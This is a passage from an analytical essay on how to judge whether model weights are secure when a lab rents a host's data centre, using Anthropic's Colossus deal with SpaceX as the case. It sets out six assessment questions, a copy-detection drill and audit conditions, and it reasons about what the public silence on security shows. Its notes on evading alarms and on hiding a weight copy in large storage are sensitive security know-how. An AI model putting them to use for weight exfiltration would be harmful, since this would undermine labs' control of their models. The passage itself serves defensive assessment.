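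| Who holds the management network? | The list of accounts, the lab's own copy of the connection log, and an attempt to connect from the host's offices | Shared accounts, or access for people who build the host's models |
| Who guards the racks? | The guards' contract, live camera pictures at the lab, and visits matched against repairs | The host employs the guards and holds the only recordings |
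| How would anyone notice a copy? | A drill | "It would show up in the logs", if the host keeps the logs |

For the drill, the lab loads a worthless model of realistic size onto a few servers and tells only a handful of its own people. With the host's written consent, the assessor's team uses an administrator's normal permissions to try to copy the model. In a second test, a technician opens a server without a work order. The assessor records whether and how quickly the lab notices. A lab that reports the activity within ten minutes has a working alarm, regardless of its documentation. If nobody has reported it after three days, the lab probably wouldn't notice a real theft in time to re-encrypt its files.

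Some people will reply that the answer is confidential. The assessor should record this as no answer, which is different from a bad one.

### What is public about Colossus

#### The announcements and later statements

Anthropic's announcement of the SpaceX deal covers the size of the site, the number of GPUs and the higher usage limits for customers. It doesn't mention encryption keys, isolation or SpaceX's staff. The word "secure" appears once, in a passage about expanding abroad, where Anthropic says it wants a secure supply chain for hardware, networking and facilities. SpaceXAI's announcement names the chips and describes what the machines can do, but doesn't mention security.

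In its June prospectus, SpaceX added that the capacity comes with "hyperscale-class CPUs, exabyte-scale storage" and fast networking. It also told investors that it owns and operates both Colossus sites, and that the structure of the deal lets it take capacity back for its own projects. Its description of the agreements doesn't cover who holds keys, how the companies separate their systems or which staff may enter.

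No later statement on keys, isolation or staff access at Colossus appears to be public, although SpaceX's and Anthropic's filings are very long and most commentary on them is about finance. Cape Fear Advisors found that, as of the end of October, no SpaceX filing after its prospectus had named Anthropic. The terms they quote from Anthropic's prospectus concern money, delivery and notice.

Techopedia quotes Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the company would be "ramping up Claude inference on Colossus" within days. In a 20 May post, reproduced in HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*, Brown wrote that Anthropic would scale up on GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June.

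That second post also shows how quickly an assessment can go out of date. On 7 May, Axios reported that xAI would keep running on Colossus 2, a separate supercomputer from the one Anthropic was renting. An assessor could reasonably have concluded that day that the host's model-builders worked elsewhere, but within two weeks Anthropic was moving into the same site.

#### The six questions applied

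| Question | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Where do decrypted weights exist? | Known for GPU memory; unknown for disks, backups and the main processors' memory | Anthropic runs inference there, or announced that it would, at both sites |
| Who controls the release policy? | Unknown | Neither company appears to have described a key service for Colossus |
| Which firmware does the lab accept? | Unknown; the hardware implies at least three approved lists | The site has H100s, H200s and GB200s |
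| Who holds the management network? | Unknown; probably SpaceX, at least at first | SpaceX owns and operates the sites |
| Who guards the racks? | Unknown; probably SpaceX | The same |
| How would anyone notice a copy? | Unknown | Neither company appears to have described its monitoring |

The term "hyperscale-class CPUs" could describe processors with or without the confidential computing that the H100s and H200s depend on. Support on the GB200s is even more doubtful, so an assessor should ask about them first, particularly those at Colossus 2, where the host also trains Grok.

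An exabyte of storage is a million terabytes, so an extra copy of a two-terabyte model would take up only 0.0002% of it. Nobody would find that copy by watching how full the disks are.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble linking Colossus 1 to two of its other campuses, more than 10 miles away. The problems were delays, ageing network equipment and the mixture of chips, and they help to explain why SpaceX was willing to rent the site out. SpaceX had therefore at least tried to connect these machines to the places where it builds Grok. The announcements give no reason to ask about these links, but an assessor should find out whether any still exist and ask to see the disconnected ends.

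The links at Colossus 2 are probably permanent. SpaceX uses that name for data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, and describes them as parts of one "coherent" training cluster, so the design is meant to connect the machines at high speed. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's share has its own switches or only its own settings on shared ones.

### What the silence shows

Some critics have treated the lack of information as evidence. flyingpenguin's polemical blog post *Anthropic Gives Your Data to Elon Musk* correctly objects that neither announcement mentions data isolation, customer-managed keys or an operator threat model. It is also right that the weights are decrypted in GPU memory and that the operator has physical access.

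The post then concludes that Musk has "surveillance over inference" and urges customers to plan their departure from Anthropic within 60 days. That conclusion doesn't follow from the announcements. They are equally compatible with a site where SpaceX's engineers can log in to every server and one where Anthropic holds the keys, runs the management network and pays the guards.

Anthropic's post gives no security details for Colossus, which is evidence of poor protection only if a well-protected deal would have been announced differently. The post suggests it would not have been. It also lists capacity deals with Amazon, with Google and Broadcom, with Microsoft and Nvidia, and with the data-centre company Fluidstack, and gives no security arrangements for any of them, although AWS has published a great deal about Nitro elsewhere. Suppose that 95% of well-protected deals and 99% of badly protected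 ones are announced without any mention of security. Someone who was 50% confident that Colossus was badly protected should then be about 51% confident after reading the post.

Anthropic's silence is slightly more informative after seven months than it was on the first day, because banks and hospitals buy Claude and a lab with strong security has a commercial reason to tell them about it. But Anthropic had already declined to discuss particular partners when Habryka challenged it in 2025, before SpaceX was a partner. A general policy of not commenting explains the silence about as well as weak security does.

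The same reasoning applies to anyone defending the deal. Anthropic has capable security engineers and strong reasons to protect its weights, but it was also desperately short of chips, so its good reputation doesn't show that SpaceX agreed to the protections those engineers would have wanted.

### Keeping details private, or showing them to an auditor

Anthropic and SpaceX have good reasons to keep some of this private. A thief who knows that an alarm sounds at 40 megabits a second can avoid setting it off by copying at 30. Firmware versions, seal designs and guards' shift times would help attackers and hardly anyone else. A lab with several hosts also has to be careful about describing each site in detail, because thieves could compare the sites and find the weakest. SpaceX has its own secrets in the same halls, and the contract may forbid Anthropic to describe them.

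These reasons are much less convincing for the basic design. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have tried to build systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key. AWS publicly describes how Nitro works, and presumably doesn't think this helps attackers much. If Anthropic alone controls key release at Colossus, it could say so at little risk. It could also safely disclose who employs the guards, but not where they are posted.

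Everything else could go to an auditor who is bound by confidentiality and publishes only the conclusions. That would break the deadlock in Habryka's dispute with Anthropic, where neither side could cite a test on the machines that run Claude. It would also help Anthropic's directors, since the people who assure them that a site is safe are under pressure to bring capacity online. The host's executives would also know that an outsider would compare the logs with the repairs.

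A few conditions decide whether such an audit would be worth having:

- Both companies have to cooperate, because SpaceX holds many of the records and controls the doors.
- The lab or an independent body should choose the auditor, who should not depend on the host for future work.
- The auditor should have to answer whether the host's management could copy the weights, as well as whether staff follow the rules.
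- The published summary should give the dates, the buildings covered, an answer to each of the six questions and any part of the site that the auditor couldn't examine.
- The auditor should return after any large change, such as a move into a second site.

The main objection is that a favourable report could make people too confident that the weights are safe. An auditor can't prove that nobody has copied them, especially since some physical attacks leave no trace. The auditor can only report which routes to the weights were closed on the days of the visit, and a careful summary would include that limit.

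Cost is a weak objection. Ten specialists working for 60 days at $2,000 a day each would cost $1.2 million. At SpaceX's full rate of about $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic pays $1.2 million in rent roughly every 17 minutes.
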